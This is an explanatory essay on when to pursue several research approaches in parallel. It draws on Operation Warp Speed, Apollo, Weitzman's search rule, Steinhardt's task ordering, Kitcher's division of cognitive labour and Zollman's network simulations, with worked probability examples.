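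Moncef Slaoui, who led the programme's scientific work, planned to back two vaccines in each of four technologies. One used genetic instructions called messenger RNA (mRNA), and another used proteins made outside the body. The other two used a harmless virus as a carrier, but only one of them used a virus that could reproduce. Slaoui said in the Milken Institute's *Conversations with Mike Milken* (2020) that he wanted two of each to hedge against failure, delay and poor execution. General Gustave Perna, who ran the logistics, told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2021) that the mix also reduced the risk that a vaccine would be too hard to manufacture.

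Having two of each guards against both a technology that doesn't work and a company that makes mistakes. Suppose each technology has a 70% chance of working, and each company then has a 50% chance of succeeding with it. If all these chances are independent, the chance of at least one vaccine is

- 70% with eight companies using one technology
- 82% with one company using each of four technologies
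- 95% with two companies using each of four technologies

Eight different technologies would do slightly better, at 97%, but only if the other four were as good as the first.

The programme carried out only part of this plan. BloombergQuint's *Operation Warp Speed Hedges Bets on Different Vaccine Platforms* lists six vaccines with announced deals and two more that were due to enter trials soon. The government never announced the last two. *COVID-19 Vaccine in Pregnant and Lactating Women* sorts the six into three technologies. None of the six used a carrier virus that can reproduce, which the plan had included.

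| Vaccine | Technology | What happened in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer–BioNTech | mRNA | Authorised in December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | Authorised in December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Carrier virus | Authorised in February 2021 |
| Novavax | Protein | Authorised in July 2022 |
| Oxford–AstraZeneca | Carrier virus | Never authorised, though widely used abroad |
| Sanofi–GSK | Protein | Never authorised, after a weak early result in older adults delayed it |

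The mRNA vaccines succeeded first, although no company had licensed one before. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* describes two of the four technologies as more established and says the programme chose them to reduce risk. Neither supplied a vaccine in time for the first mass vaccinations, so a director who had backed only those two would have waited until 2022 for a vaccine.

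The six vaccines were less independent than they looked. All six taught the body to recognise the same protein on the surface of the virus, so they shared the weakness of the imaginary laboratory's four vaccines. Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca also used the same factory in Baltimore. In early 2021, workers there contaminated a batch of one vaccine with material from the other, ruining up to 15 million doses. Backing two companies gives less protection against poor execution if both hire the same contractor.

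*SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* puts government spending at more than $18 billion, which paid for development and for hundreds of millions of doses ordered before the trials had finished. The American economy produces about $21 trillion a year in 2020 prices, so if the virus was holding output down by 3%, each day cost about $1.7 billion. At that rate, the programme would have paid for itself by bringing vaccines forward by about eleven days, even without counting the lives it saved.

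It is harder to tell how much of the speed came from backing several vaccines. Pfizer, whose vaccine was authorised first, took a large advance order from the programme but no development money. It might have finished at about the same time if the government had backed nobody else. But one company could not have supplied the whole country quickly, so Moderna's vaccine still mattered after Pfizer's had succeeded, even though the simple calculations give a second success no value.

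### How many vaccines should a government back?

In *Preparing for a Pandemic*, the economists Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) concluded that the United States should have backed more vaccine candidates in parallel. They modelled how governments could buy factory space for vaccines before knowing which ones will work, and found that the best portfolio for a country like the United States held well over a dozen candidates. They argued that governments should pay for the factories directly and take on most of the risk of failure, so that companies would start building before trial results came in.

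Scherer's rule for adding approaches gives a similar answer with rough numbers. Suppose each candidate costs $3 billion, about the average for the six vaccines, and has an independent 20% chance of success. If an early vaccine is worth $500 billion to the country, the government should back 16 candidates. If it is worth half as much, the number drops only to 13. Stopping at eight would be right only if an early vaccine were worth between about $72 billion and $89 billion, far less than the pandemic was costing.

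Unlike Scherer's rule, the model by Ahuja and colleagues accounts for shared failures. It includes problems that can affect every vaccine using the same technology, or all vaccines at once. In the model, extra candidates also get people their doses sooner, because each success adds more factories.

Both calculations assume that a larger programme can find enough good candidates, trial volunteers, skilled staff and raw materials. Operation Warp Speed planned for eight candidates and announced only six, so money may not have been the only limit. The results also apply mainly to emergencies. When a success is worth hundreds of times the cost of an attempt, almost any reasonable calculation favours many attempts, but few research problems have such high stakes.

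### An experiment with web advertisements

Researchers can compare the two strategies directly in small projects, though they can't rerun the Manhattan Project with one method to see what would have changed. Dow, Glassco and colleagues (2010), in *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy*, asked 33 people with little design experience to make a web advertisement for a magazine. Each person made several prototypes and then a final version. Half of them worked in series and received written criticism after each prototype. The others worked in parallel, making three prototypes before they got any criticism and then two more.

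Both groups made the same number of prototypes and received the same amount of criticism, so the experiment tested only the timing. The researchers then ran the final advertisements online and counted how often people clicked on them. Experts also rated the advertisements, and other people judged how much each participant's prototypes differed from one another.

The parallel group did better on every measure. Its advertisements attracted more clicks and higher ratings, its prototypes were more varied, and its members gained more confidence in their ability to do the task. This is surprising, because the series group had more chances to learn from one attempt before starting the next. Dow and colleagues suggest that people learn more from criticism when they can compare several designs, and that someone who gets criticism on one design tends to keep improving that design instead of trying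 another. The second explanation fits the earlier experiments on design fixation.

The experiment is weak evidence on whether a laboratory should pay for a second team, because the parallel group got no extra attempts and a prototype took minutes to make. It is more relevant to one researcher with several rough ideas, who may do better to sketch three and show them to a colleague together than to polish the first. Even that conclusion is tentative, because the experiment had only 33 participants, all beginners, and one task.

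### Projects that needed only one path

Most of the evidence from large projects comes from successes. Scherer mentions Thomas Edison, who reportedly tested 1,600 materials for his lamp filament, and DuPont, which made 81 compounds in the search that led to nylon. He thinks such cases are probably typical, but admits nobody has systematic evidence on how widely organisations use parallel strategies. A list of famous inventions leaves out teams that tested many materials and found nothing, as well as teams whose first choice worked, since those make less interesting stories.

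Parallel work can also be wasteful. In the late 1950s the US Air Force developed a medium-range missile called Thor while the Army developed another, Jupiter, with about the same range and a closely related engine. Both worked, and the United States deployed both for a few years before retiring them in 1963. Having two missiles protected the country if one programme was badly run, but a serious fault in the engine could have stopped both. Each service also wanted to control the new weapon, which gave it a reason to continue that had little to do with hedging. *The Politics of Weapons Innovation* (1969), by the political scientist Michael Armacost, covers the dispute.

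The Apollo programme shows that a single plan can work well. NASA considered three ways to land astronauts on the Moon: sending one enormous rocket straight there, assembling a spacecraft in orbit around the Earth, or leaving the main craft in orbit around the Moon and sending down a small lander. In July 1962 it chose the lander, and it never built the other two systems. Astronauts landed seven years later. Like the Manhattan Project, Apollo had a deadline and a huge budget. But Apollo's engineers could compare their three plans on paper by calculating how much each would have to lift, while the physicists of 1942 could not calculate which separation plant would break down.

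The Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed also had a clear test of success, which a manager needs in order to tell which approach to keep. *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty* uses a computer simulation to compare adjusting one approach as the team learns with running several independently and picking a winner. Adjusting one approach works better when the project faces surprises that nobody could foresee and the team can't test its work under realistic conditions. This is only a simulation, but it limits what other fields can learn from the bomb and the vaccines.

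Even Apollo hedged where a part looked likely to fail. The lander had a single engine to lift the astronauts off the Moon, with no backup if it failed to fire. When Bell's engine showed unstable combustion in tests, NASA paid a second company, Rocketdyne, to develop an alternative injector, the part that sprays in the fuel. Bell's engine flew with Rocketdyne's injector.

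## How should plans be added, dropped and finally chosen?

The Manhattan Project dropped the centrifuge after its test machines kept breaking, and NASA paid for a second injector when Bell's engine burned unevenly. In both cases managers reacted to test results as they came in. In *staged selection*, a director writes down beforehand what result would end each approach. She then starts many approaches with a cheap test of each and spends larger sums only on those that pass.

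Suppose each candidate vaccine costs $10 million to develop and has an independent 20% chance of working, and a working vaccine is worth $100 million. By Scherer's rule for adding approaches, a laboratory should start four. Now suppose the laboratory can run an animal test first, and the $10 million includes its cost. Every vaccine that would work passes the test, and so do a quarter of those that wouldn't. Out of 100 vaccines, 20 good ones and 20 bad ones would pass, so a vaccine that passes has a 50% chance of working.

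If the test costs $1 million, finishing a survivor costs another $9 million. The first survivor adds $50 million of expected benefit, the second $25 million and the third $12.5 million. A fourth would add only $6.25 million, which is less than the cost of finishing it, so the laboratory should finish at most three. The table shows how many vaccines it should start.

| Cost of the test | Vaccines to start | Average spending ($ million) | Chance of success | Expected profit ($ million) |
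|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 4 | 40.0 | 59% | 19.0 |
| $5 million | 5 | 35.0 | 67% | 32.3 |
| $3 million | 6 | 33.2 | 73% | 39.3 |
| $1 million | 9 | 33.2 | 82% | 49.1 |

With the cheapest test, the laboratory starts developing more than twice as many vaccines as it would with no test, but it spends less because it finishes fewer than three on average.

Real tests also reject some good approaches. If the $1 million test wrongly rejected one good vaccine in ten, the expected profit would fall only to about $46 million. If it rejected half of the good vaccines and the director never finished a rejected one, the expected profit would be about $29 million, still more than without a test. A rough test is worth having if it is cheap and she can start plenty of approaches.

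The director should set the passing mark before she sees any results, because afterwards she can usually find an excuse for a disappointing result, especially if she chose the approach herself. She might decide, for example, that a vaccine goes no further unless 14 of 20 animals stay healthy after infection. The mark should be stricter when other promising vaccines remain. A vaccine that will cost another $9 million to finish and has no rivals is worth finishing if it has more than a 9% chance of working. If the laboratory is already finishing two others with a 50% chance each, the same vaccine needs more than a 36% chance.

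Investors in new companies make similar decisions. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, argue that a new firm's chances of success are low and that nobody can know them without investing. A few investors decide which firms continue, and their incentives and difficulty coordinating can lead them to drop an idea before it reaches a market. Writing down the result a plan must reach to continue helps stop people from changing their minds later, but it doesn't help if the person who sets that requirement has the wrong incentives.

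Some research laboratories seem to value early exploration. *Exploit or Explore?* modeled how scientific laboratories divide their resources and simulated what would have happened if they had not explored. Their simulated output and citations fell substantially, though this result depends on how well the model fits the laboratories.

### When a failure may only mean that the problem is hard

An approach can fail because it is bad, or because the problem is hard and even a good approach needs more time. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a researcher who can work on existing approaches or use resources to think up a new one. Each approach is either sound or hopeless, and sound approaches produce results faster if the problem is easy. If the researcher knows how hard the problem is, she never returns to an approach she has abandoned, but if she doesn't know, she does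 best by alternating between trying new approaches and going back to old ones.

Suppose an approach has a 50% chance of being sound, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. Each month of work on a sound approach has a 50% chance of solving an easy problem and a 10% chance of solving a hard one. After two months without success, the chance that the first approach is sound falls to 35%. If five other approaches then fail for two months each, the chance that the problem is hard rises to 90%. Two months of failure on a hard problem is only weak evidence against an approach, so the chance that the first one is sound rises again, to 42%.

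A director should drop an approach in a way that lets her return to it, as Oppenheimer did when he wound down the plutonium gun. She also has a reason to give each approach more time as failures build up. In Wu's model, existing approaches must receive more effort as time passes before a new one is worth starting.

The person doing the work may not choose well when to try a new approach. In Wu's model, an entrepreneur funded by an investor spends too long on each approach and tries too few new ones, even though both want success as soon as possible. The investor can correct this by giving the entrepreneur a larger share of any success, but that leaves less for the investor.

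### Which approach to try first

If the director can pursue only one approach at a time, she has to choose which to try first. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) imagined a company with two possible ways to make a product more cheaply. It will use at most one of them, and it won't know how much either would save until it has finished researching it. The interest rate is 10% a period.

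| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Research cost | 15 | 20 |
| Time | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Possible savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with a 20% chance, otherwise nothing |
| Value if the company researches nothing else | 55.5 | 19.7 |

The company should research omega first, even though alpha is cheaper, faster and safer and saves more on average. Starting with omega and moving on to alpha if omega fails is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

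Weitzman's rule finds the right order by giving each option a *reservation value*. This is the guaranteed payoff that would make the company indifferent between taking it and researching the option with that payoff to fall back on. For alpha, the reservation value z satisfies

z = −15 + (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × z) / 1.1

which gives 55.8. The company would keep z if alpha saved only 55, so z takes the place of 55 in the formula. For omega,

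z = −20 + (0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × z) / 1.21

which gives 58.0. The company should always research the option with the highest reservation value next, and stop once its best result so far exceeds the reservation value of everything it hasn't tried. If omega saves 240, it stops. Otherwise it researches alpha.

Omega goes first because a success would end the search and a failure would leave alpha available. The order doesn't depend on how bad the poor outcomes are. Weitzman concluded that options with a small chance of a very large payoff are good candidates for early research, although here the right order gains less than 1%.

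If every success is worth the same and delay doesn't matter, the rule simplifies to starting with the plan that has the highest chance of success per dollar. Suppose the protein vaccine costs $10 million and has a 25% chance, while the killed virus costs $20 million and has a 40% chance. The protein offers 2.5 percentage points per million dollars and the killed virus only 2, so the director should try the protein first. That order costs $25 million on average, compared with $26 million for the reverse.

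The rule needs strong assumptions. The searcher must know the odds and costs, and the options must be independent. She must finish researching one option before starting another. She can return to any earlier result but keeps only one. The economist Laura Doval points out another simplifying assumption, that the searcher cannot adopt an option without investigating it first.

Weitzman listed most of these limits himself, including the lack of parallel work. If the company in his example starts omega at once and alpha one period later, both finish together. This plan is worth about 57.3, more than running the projects one after the other, in either order. The company sometimes pays for alpha unnecessarily, but it never has to wait an extra period for alpha after omega fails.

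A deadline can also reverse the order. If the company must finish within two periods and can research only one option at a time, it should choose alpha, because it would have no time to try alpha after omega. When options are related, Weitzman thought it plausible that the company should start with one whose result would also be informative about the others, but he had no simple rule for this case. He suggested treating his rule as a rough guide for more complicated projects.

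### Which step to do first

A director must also choose the order of the steps within a plan. In his essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, Jacob Steinhardt draws on his own work in machine learning to consider projects in which every step must succeed. He used to do the easy steps first, but often then reached a hard one that made him abandon the whole plan. He now starts with the steps that provide the most information per unit of time.

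The protein vaccine needs four conditions to hold, each with an 80% chance. Suppose the storage test takes two weeks, the immune test two months, the production test four months and the final trial 18 months, and the team can run them in any order. Running them from quickest to slowest takes 13.9 months on average before the plan fails or succeeds, compared with 22.7 months from slowest to quickest. When all the tests are equally likely to fail, the quick ones should go first because a failure then spares the team the longer tests.

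When the chances of success differ, the director can compare how much time each order would save on average. In one of Steinhardt's examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, while a hard task takes 240 minutes and has a 40% chance. If the easy task goes first, there is a 10% chance that it fails and the director saves 240 minutes, which averages 24 minutes. If the hard task goes first, there is a 60% chance that it fails and the director saves 30 minutes, which averages 18, so the easy task should go first.

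This comparison assumes that people discover a failure only when they finish a task. Steinhardt also considers failures that can show up at any moment. If p is the chance of success and t is the time a task takes, its failure rate is

ln(1/p) / t

The easy task has a rate of about 0.21 an hour and the hard task about 0.23, so now the hard task should go first. The two methods disagree only because the two tasks are close in this example. When he compares a 12-hour calculation with a 90% chance of success to an unfamiliar two-hour task with a 65% chance, both methods put the unfamiliar task first by a wide margin.

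To order tasks by the first method, the director can divide each task's chance of failure by its time and start with the highest result. Steinhardt prefers the second method for long lists because he thinks the first would require comparing every possible order, but this calculation makes that unnecessary. The director can therefore choose whichever method better describes how her tasks fail.

A researcher can often do better by investigating a step before carrying it out. If a project needs a large dataset and then a model trained on it, Steinhardt would first download a few thousand examples to check whether they look suitable. To judge a system with three parts, he might replace a difficult part with a version that has an unfair advantage, such as access to the right answers. If the system still performs badly, building the real part won't fix it. He generally tests whether every part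 is feasible, as far as possible, before building any of them.

Steps can also depend on one another. If a proof has three steps and there are ten ways to attempt each, a researcher has 30 things to try if the steps can be solved separately, but 1,000 if they work only in the right combination. In the second case, one failed attempt rules out only 0.1% of the possibilities. Steinhardt therefore tries to find out why an attempt failed, hoping to rule out a whole approach. He once spent months on several approaches before realising that they were all failing for the same reason, which he had enough data to see after a couple of weeks' work.

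He also sets a high standard for ruling out an approach. Losing enthusiasm after a few failures is a reason to look for a proof that the approach can't work, but it isn't a proof. If he looks for a proof and doesn't find one, he often becomes more optimistic.

Steinhardt reports that he went from making little progress in over a year to finishing a project about every four months, though he had made other changes too. He believes ordering tasks by failure rate should make people two to three times as efficient, but he gives no measurements. The arithmetic supports this ordering if the estimates are good, but he admits that real estimates are rough.

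### When nobody can agree on the odds

All these methods need probabilities, but under deep uncertainty a director may have none that her colleagues accept. At RAND, Robert Lempert and colleagues developed *robust decision making*, a method for finding a plan that does tolerably well across many possible futures. Lempert (2025) describes its aim in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* as "not to make better predictions, but to yield better decisions".

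Analysts and decision-makers first agree on the goals, the possible actions and the unknowns. The analysts then use a computer model to test each proposed plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for the conditions under which a plan fails, revise the plan to deal with them, and test it again. Finally, the decision-makers compare the trade-offs between the plans.

A small version with two futures can be worked out by hand. Suppose the laboratory can fund four vaccines. Vaccines of one kind target the virus's surface protein, and each has a 40% chance of working if the protein stays the same but no chance if it changes. Each vaccine of the other kind has a 20% chance in either case. *Regret* is how far a choice falls short of the best choice for the future that actually happens.

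| Surface-protein vaccines | Other vaccines | Chance of success if the protein stays the same | Chance if it changes | Largest regret (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 87% | 0% | 59 |
| 3 | 1 | 83% | 20% | 39 |
| 2 | 2 | 77% | 36% | 23 |
| 1 | 3 | 69% | 49% | 18 |
| 0 | 4 | 59% | 59% | 28 |

Funding one surface-protein vaccine and three others has the smallest maximum regret. The director can choose this mix without estimating how likely the protein is to change.

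She can also work out how sure she would need to be to choose something else. Funding only surface-protein vaccines is best if the chance that the protein stays the same is above about 82%, and funding none of them is best if the chance is below 50%. Her colleagues may find it easier to agree that the chance is between 50% and 80% than to settle on one number, and that range would rule out both extremes.

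The result depends on which futures the analysts include. If they had left out the possibility that the protein changes, four surface-protein vaccines would have looked best. Adding a very unlikely disaster can also push the director towards a costly precaution, because the largest regret isn't weighted by likelihood. Running thousands of futures makes it less likely that an important one is missed, but the model still contains only the uncertainties that somebody thought to include.

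A plan can also change as the future becomes clearer. Haasnoot and colleagues, in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), advise planners to commit to short-term actions and set up a framework to guide later ones. Planners work out the conditions under which each action would stop meeting its goal, and which actions could replace it. They draw the possible sequences as a metro-style map, which also shows when one choice would close off others. They then choose signals to watch and decide what readings should make them switch to another action.

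The switch has to begin before the current action fails. Suppose a surface-protein vaccine stops being useful when half of all virus samples carry a changed protein, and that share doubles every two months. If switching to another vaccine takes eight months, the laboratory must begin when the share reaches about 3%, because four doublings will take it to about 50%. At such a low share, chance variation may cause a false alarm, so the director might first take a cheap step, such as reserving a factory, and wait for a second measurement before paying for the rest.

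Water managers in the Netherlands use adaptive pathways to plan for floods and droughts, where they can measure river levels and know roughly how long a dyke takes to build. Research is harder to plan this way because often nobody knows what an early sign of trouble would look like. But a laboratory can still monitor the conditions its plans explicitly depend on. It can do this alongside applying the passing marks in staged selection, since an approach can pass all its own tests and still become useless because something outside the laboratory has changed.

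### Trying many approaches or learning within one

A team that meets a surprise can change its approach or rely on other teams that started with different ones. Svenja Sommer and Christoph Loch compared these two options in *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty* by simulating projects as a search over a landscape, where each point is a possible design and its height is the payoff. A team takes small steps uphill until it reaches a peak, which may be far from the highest one. In a complex project, where many design choices affect one another, the landscape has more peaks.

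If the teams know everything that affects the payoff, greater complexity is a reason to run more teams, because each may reach a different local optimum. If important factors are unknown, greater complexity can be a reason to run fewer, because it makes each trial less informative. The teams are then working from an incomplete picture of the payoff, and the design that looks best may turn out badly in use.

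*Managing Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty in Startup Companies* (Sommer, Loch and Dong, 2009) tested predictions like these on 58 start-ups in Shanghai. Ordinary risk planning was enough when the business was simple and few surprises were likely. Learning and changing course had the most potential when unforeseen factors mattered a lot. When the business was also complex, trying several approaches in parallel did best, as long as the company could delay its choice until it saw how each performed in the real market.

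The study covers one city, and companies that kept several approaches going may have had other advantages. But its findings are consistent with the simulation's on the importance of realistic tests. A laboratory that can run a full trial of two vaccines should be slow to choose between them on animal results alone. If it can't test them realistically, it has less reason to pay for both and more reason to keep revising one as results come in.

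### Working on what several plans have in common

In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*, a 2022 LessWrong post, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth advises researchers in a poorly understood field to write several plans, look for problems that obstruct many of them, and work on those problems, which he calls *robust bottlenecks*. The plans serve only as predictions of how the work might go, so a researcher can change them without starting again.

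Wentworth's main example is someone who wanted to build an amplifier from solid materials in 1940, before anyone knew how. He says he would have looked for ways to build prototypes quickly, map the electric fields inside materials, and find out which conditions he had to control to repeat a strange result. This might have drawn attention to the purity of silicon and the surfaces between materials, both of which turned out to be crucial. But he chose these tasks knowing how the problem was eventually solved, so the example illustrates his method but is weak evidence that it works.

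He also says that he had planned to align AI systems directly with human values, but later came to think that *corrigibility*, roughly an AI system's willingness to let people correct it, was probably a better target. His research hardly changed, because he was mostly studying how minds and machines form abstract concepts, which he thought both plans needed. As further evidence, he notes that two other alignment researchers, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, had moved towards similar questions. This is weak evidence, since researchers in a small field read each other's work, and agreement that a problem is important doesn't show that solving it would be enough.

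When several plans share a serious problem, working on that problem can help more than improving any one plan. Suppose three vaccines all need a reliable way to measure immunity, which the laboratory has a 50% chance of developing, and each vaccine then has an independent 40% chance of working. The chance of getting at least one vaccine is 39%. Raising the chance of developing the measurement to 75% would increase this to 59%, while raising one vaccine's chance of working to 65% would increase it only to 44%.

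A need that all the plans share isn't always the main obstacle. If the laboratory already had a 95% chance of developing the measurement, making it certain would add only 4 percentage points to the overall chance of success, while raising one vaccine's chance from 40% to 65% would add almost 9. All the plans fail if the shared need can't be met, so the director has good reason to look for another plan that doesn't depend on it, as well as to work on meeting it.

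Sometimes the plans share no bottleneck. The Manhattan Project's methods for separating uranium came close to this. Each had its own faults, such as corroding barriers or vibrating centrifuges, and work on a shared need such as the uranium supply would not have fixed them. The engineers had to solve each fault separately or drop the method.

In such a case Wentworth's method gives a researcher nothing to work on, and she has to choose between improving one plan and adding another. If three vaccines share no obstacle and each has an independent 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 78%. Either raising one vaccine's chance to 65% or adding a fourth vaccine with a 40% chance would bring this to 87%. Looking for a shared bottleneck is still worthwhile, because if a careful search finds none, the plans are less likely to fail together, so running them in parallel gives more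 protection.

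## Should each researcher hold several plans, or should the field?

In most of the examples so far, a director decides which approaches to fund and which to drop. In a field without a director, whether researchers spread across enough approaches depends on what they want, what they know about each other's work, and who pays them.

### Two methods and one molecule

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) describes an imaginary community of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can photograph it with X-rays and rule out structures that don't fit, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising, so each chemist sensibly uses them. But only model-building would have worked, so none of the chemists has found the structure.

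Kitcher assumes that a method's chance of success depends on how many people use it. In one version, the chance rises quickly at first and then levels off towards a ceiling P, so n chemists give the method a chance of

P × (1 − e^(−kn))

where k measures how much each chemist adds. Suppose there are 20 chemists, the ceiling is 50% for X-rays and 30% for model-building, and k is 0.2, which means that each extra chemist closes about 18% of the remaining gap. Kitcher also assumes that at most one method can work, so the community's chance is the sum of the two. With n chemists on X-rays, it is

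0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.2n)) + 0.3 × (1 − e^(−0.2(20 − n)))

If all 20 chemists use X-rays, the community has a 49% chance of finding the structure. The twentieth chemist adds only 0.2 percentage points, while the first to try model-building would add 5.4. The best split is 11 on X-rays and 9 on model-building, which gives a 69.5% chance. Ignoring model-building would be right only if its highest possible chance of success were below about 1%. If both methods could work, independently of each other, the best split would be 12 on X-rays and 8 on model-building, and the chance would be about 59%, still well above 49%.

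Kitcher then describes a neighbouring country whose chemists care only about winning a prize for the discovery. If a method works, everyone using it is equally likely to win, so a chemist's chance of winning is her group's chance of success divided by the number of chemists in it. When all 20 use X-rays, each has a 2.5% chance of the prize. A chemist who switches to model-building alone has a 5.4% chance, so she switches. Others follow until 14 are left on X-rays, and then nobody gains by switching.

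| How the chemists choose | Using X-rays | Building models | Chance of finding the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone joins the more promising method | 20 | 0 | 49.1% |
| Everyone tries to win the prize | 14 | 6 | 67.9% |
| Best split for the community | 11 | 9 | 69.5% |

The prize-seekers do much better than the chemists who only want to use the best method. They stop just short of the best split because a chemist there would have a 4.0% chance of the prize using X-rays and only 2.8% building models. A funder who wanted nine model-builders would have to make up for their worse odds, perhaps with longer contracts.

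Sometimes a method has little chance of success until several people work on it. In another of Kitcher's versions, the chance rises slowly as people join, then quickly, then slowly again. If each method needs eight chemists to reach its maximum chance of success, and all 20 chemists are working on X-rays, each has a 2.5% chance of the prize. One who switches to model-building alone has only a 1.3% chance, and two who switch together have 2.3% each. Three have 3.2% each, and once they have switched, others gain by joining them. Kitcher concludes that a field benefits from having some laboratory heads who can move a whole team at once.

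The prize works only if the chemists judge the odds fairly well. If they all believed model-building had a ceiling of 10%, none of them would leave X-rays. A director with the same mistaken belief would still assign six of the 20 to model-building, because she would compare what the last person adds to each method, not how many people share a prize. Kitcher replies that his exact probabilities idealise the rough sense scientists often have that too many people are using a method. But *Division of Cognitive Labor*, the web page of a later research project, reports that its author and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions in models like Kitcher's and got qualitatively different behaviour. So a prize can spread researchers out, but a field can't count on it to produce the best split.

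### Working on a theory without believing it

Kitcher distinguishes believing a theory from pursuing it. A lone researcher who wants true beliefs should work on the theory that looks most likely to be true. In a community, she can sensibly work on a theory that she and her colleagues think is probably false, because the others are already working on the most likely one.

Kitcher's historical examples are scientists who believed in a theory that most of their colleagues rejected. Joseph Priestley went on defending phlogiston, a substance that burning objects supposedly gave off, after nearly all other chemists had abandoned it. The geologist Alexander du Toit supported continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when physicists seemed to have shown that no force could move a continent. Kitcher thinks both fields were better off with a few such people, although only du Toit turned out to be right.

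A field shouldn't always divide itself between rival theories, since work on a false theory may be wasted. Suppose two theories are 55% and 45% likely to be true. In Kitcher's model, a field that puts everyone on the favourite gains that theory's full value if it is true and loses the same amount if it is false, for an average gain of 10% of that value. If the field divides, it gains only when the true theory overcomes its current problems, and then it gains less. If there is a 50% chance of this and the gain is half as large, the average is 25%, so the field should divide. If the theories were 70% and 30% likely, backing the favourite would gain 40% on average, which is better than dividing.

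### Credit for being first

Scientists compete for credit, and nearly all of it goes to whoever makes a discovery first. Michael Strevens argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that this *priority rule* helps society divide researchers among approaches efficiently when a second success adds little to the first.

For example, one laboratory is already pursuing an approach with a 50% chance of working. A second laboratory can copy it, in which case both succeed or both fail, or try a different approach with an independent 40% chance. If universities rewarded every success equally, the second laboratory would copy, because 50% is better than 40%. If only the first to succeed gets credit, and each is equally likely to be first when both succeed, the second laboratory has a 25% chance of credit if it copies and a 30% chance if it tries the different approach. It therefore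 chooses the different approach, which raises the chance that at least one laboratory succeeds from 50% to 70%.

But suppose the different approach has only a 30% chance of working. Trying it would still raise the chance that at least one laboratory succeeds from 50% to 65%. But the second laboratory would have only a 22.5% chance of credit, compared with 25% if it copied, so it copies. Most of the benefit would go to its rival, whose chance of credit would rise from 25% to 42.5%.

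Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, show that this problem is quite general. In their model, two firms each choose a project from a line. Projects that are close together tend to succeed or fail together, and more unusual projects, further from the middle, cost more or are less likely to work. The winner takes everything. Even if the winner receives the full value of the discovery to society, the firms choose projects that are more alike than they should be, because a firm that moves away from its rival makes it more likely that the rival succeeds when the firm fails, which benefits society but not the firm.

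Dasgupta and Maskin tentatively conclude that academics work on projects that are "far too similar", rather than trying to be different from their rivals. They didn't measure how similar academics' projects are. They also point out that several people often make the same discovery independently, but this alone is not evidence of too much similarity, because even a well-chosen set of projects will sometimes produce the same success twice.

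This result holds only if unusual projects have a disadvantage. If the different approach in the example also had a 50% chance of success, the second laboratory would have a 37.5% chance of credit and would choose it without encouragement. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, likewise found that neither firms nor society prefer similar projects for their own sake. Researchers crowd into the same approaches because unused ones are often harder, less familiar or less likely to work. A funder can reduce this disadvantage by paying for equipment or training.

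Letina (2016), in *The road not taken*, found that stronger competition between firms increases the variety of projects they develop, while a merger reduces both variety and duplication. Competition can also affect which problems researchers work on. In a model by Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), firms put too many resources into the problems with the highest returns and tackle good problems too early. A field can therefore try many approaches to a fashionable question while almost nobody works on a less fashionable one.

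The priority rule can also make results less reliable. Romero's *Novelty vs. Replicability* (2017) argues that the rule systematically discourages replication because researchers get little credit for checking someone else's finding. Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* models scientists racing to publish and predicts that the most promising projects attract the most competitors, and are therefore the most rushed and lowest in quality. Unreliable results are a particular problem for a field that uses them to decide which approaches to drop.

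### How a field can drop the right approach

For much of the twentieth century, doctors thought stomach acid caused ulcers. Some researchers had suspected bacteria since 1875, and both explanations had supporters until 1954, when a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined samples from over 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach. He had used a stain that doesn't show the ulcer-causing bacteria well, but most researchers gave up on the bacterial explanation after his study. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958, apparently with success, but he couldn't get his results published and the authorities eventually fined him. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that these bacteria cause most ulcers.

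Zollman (2009) tells this story in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* because he thinks nobody in it behaved badly. Palmer's study was large and careful, and any sensible researcher who read it would have given more weight to the acid hypothesis. The mistake lasted because so many people read the study and reacted the same way.

In Zollman's computer simulation, researchers choose between two treatments, one of which works very slightly more often. In each round, each researcher gives 1,000 patients only the treatment she currently thinks is better, then updates her opinion using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with. Zollman compared groups in which everyone sees all the results with groups arranged in a ring, in which each researcher sees only her own and her two neighbours' results. The fully connected groups agreed sooner, but the rings agreed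 on the better treatment more often.

Bad luck explains the difference. If the old treatment is known to work 50% of the time and the new one actually works 50.1% of the time, about 46% of batches of 1,000 patients will make the new one look worse. If everyone sees the same bad results, they may all give up the new treatment, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. In a ring, only a few people see the bad results at first, so others keep testing the new treatment.

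Stubbornness has a similar effect. When Zollman gave the researchers opinions so strong that results from thousands of patients barely changed them, the fully connected groups did best, because such stubborn researchers needed all the evidence they could get. But groups that were both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree within 10,000 rounds. Zollman concludes that a field needs *transient diversity*, variety that lasts long enough for people to test each option properly and then ends.

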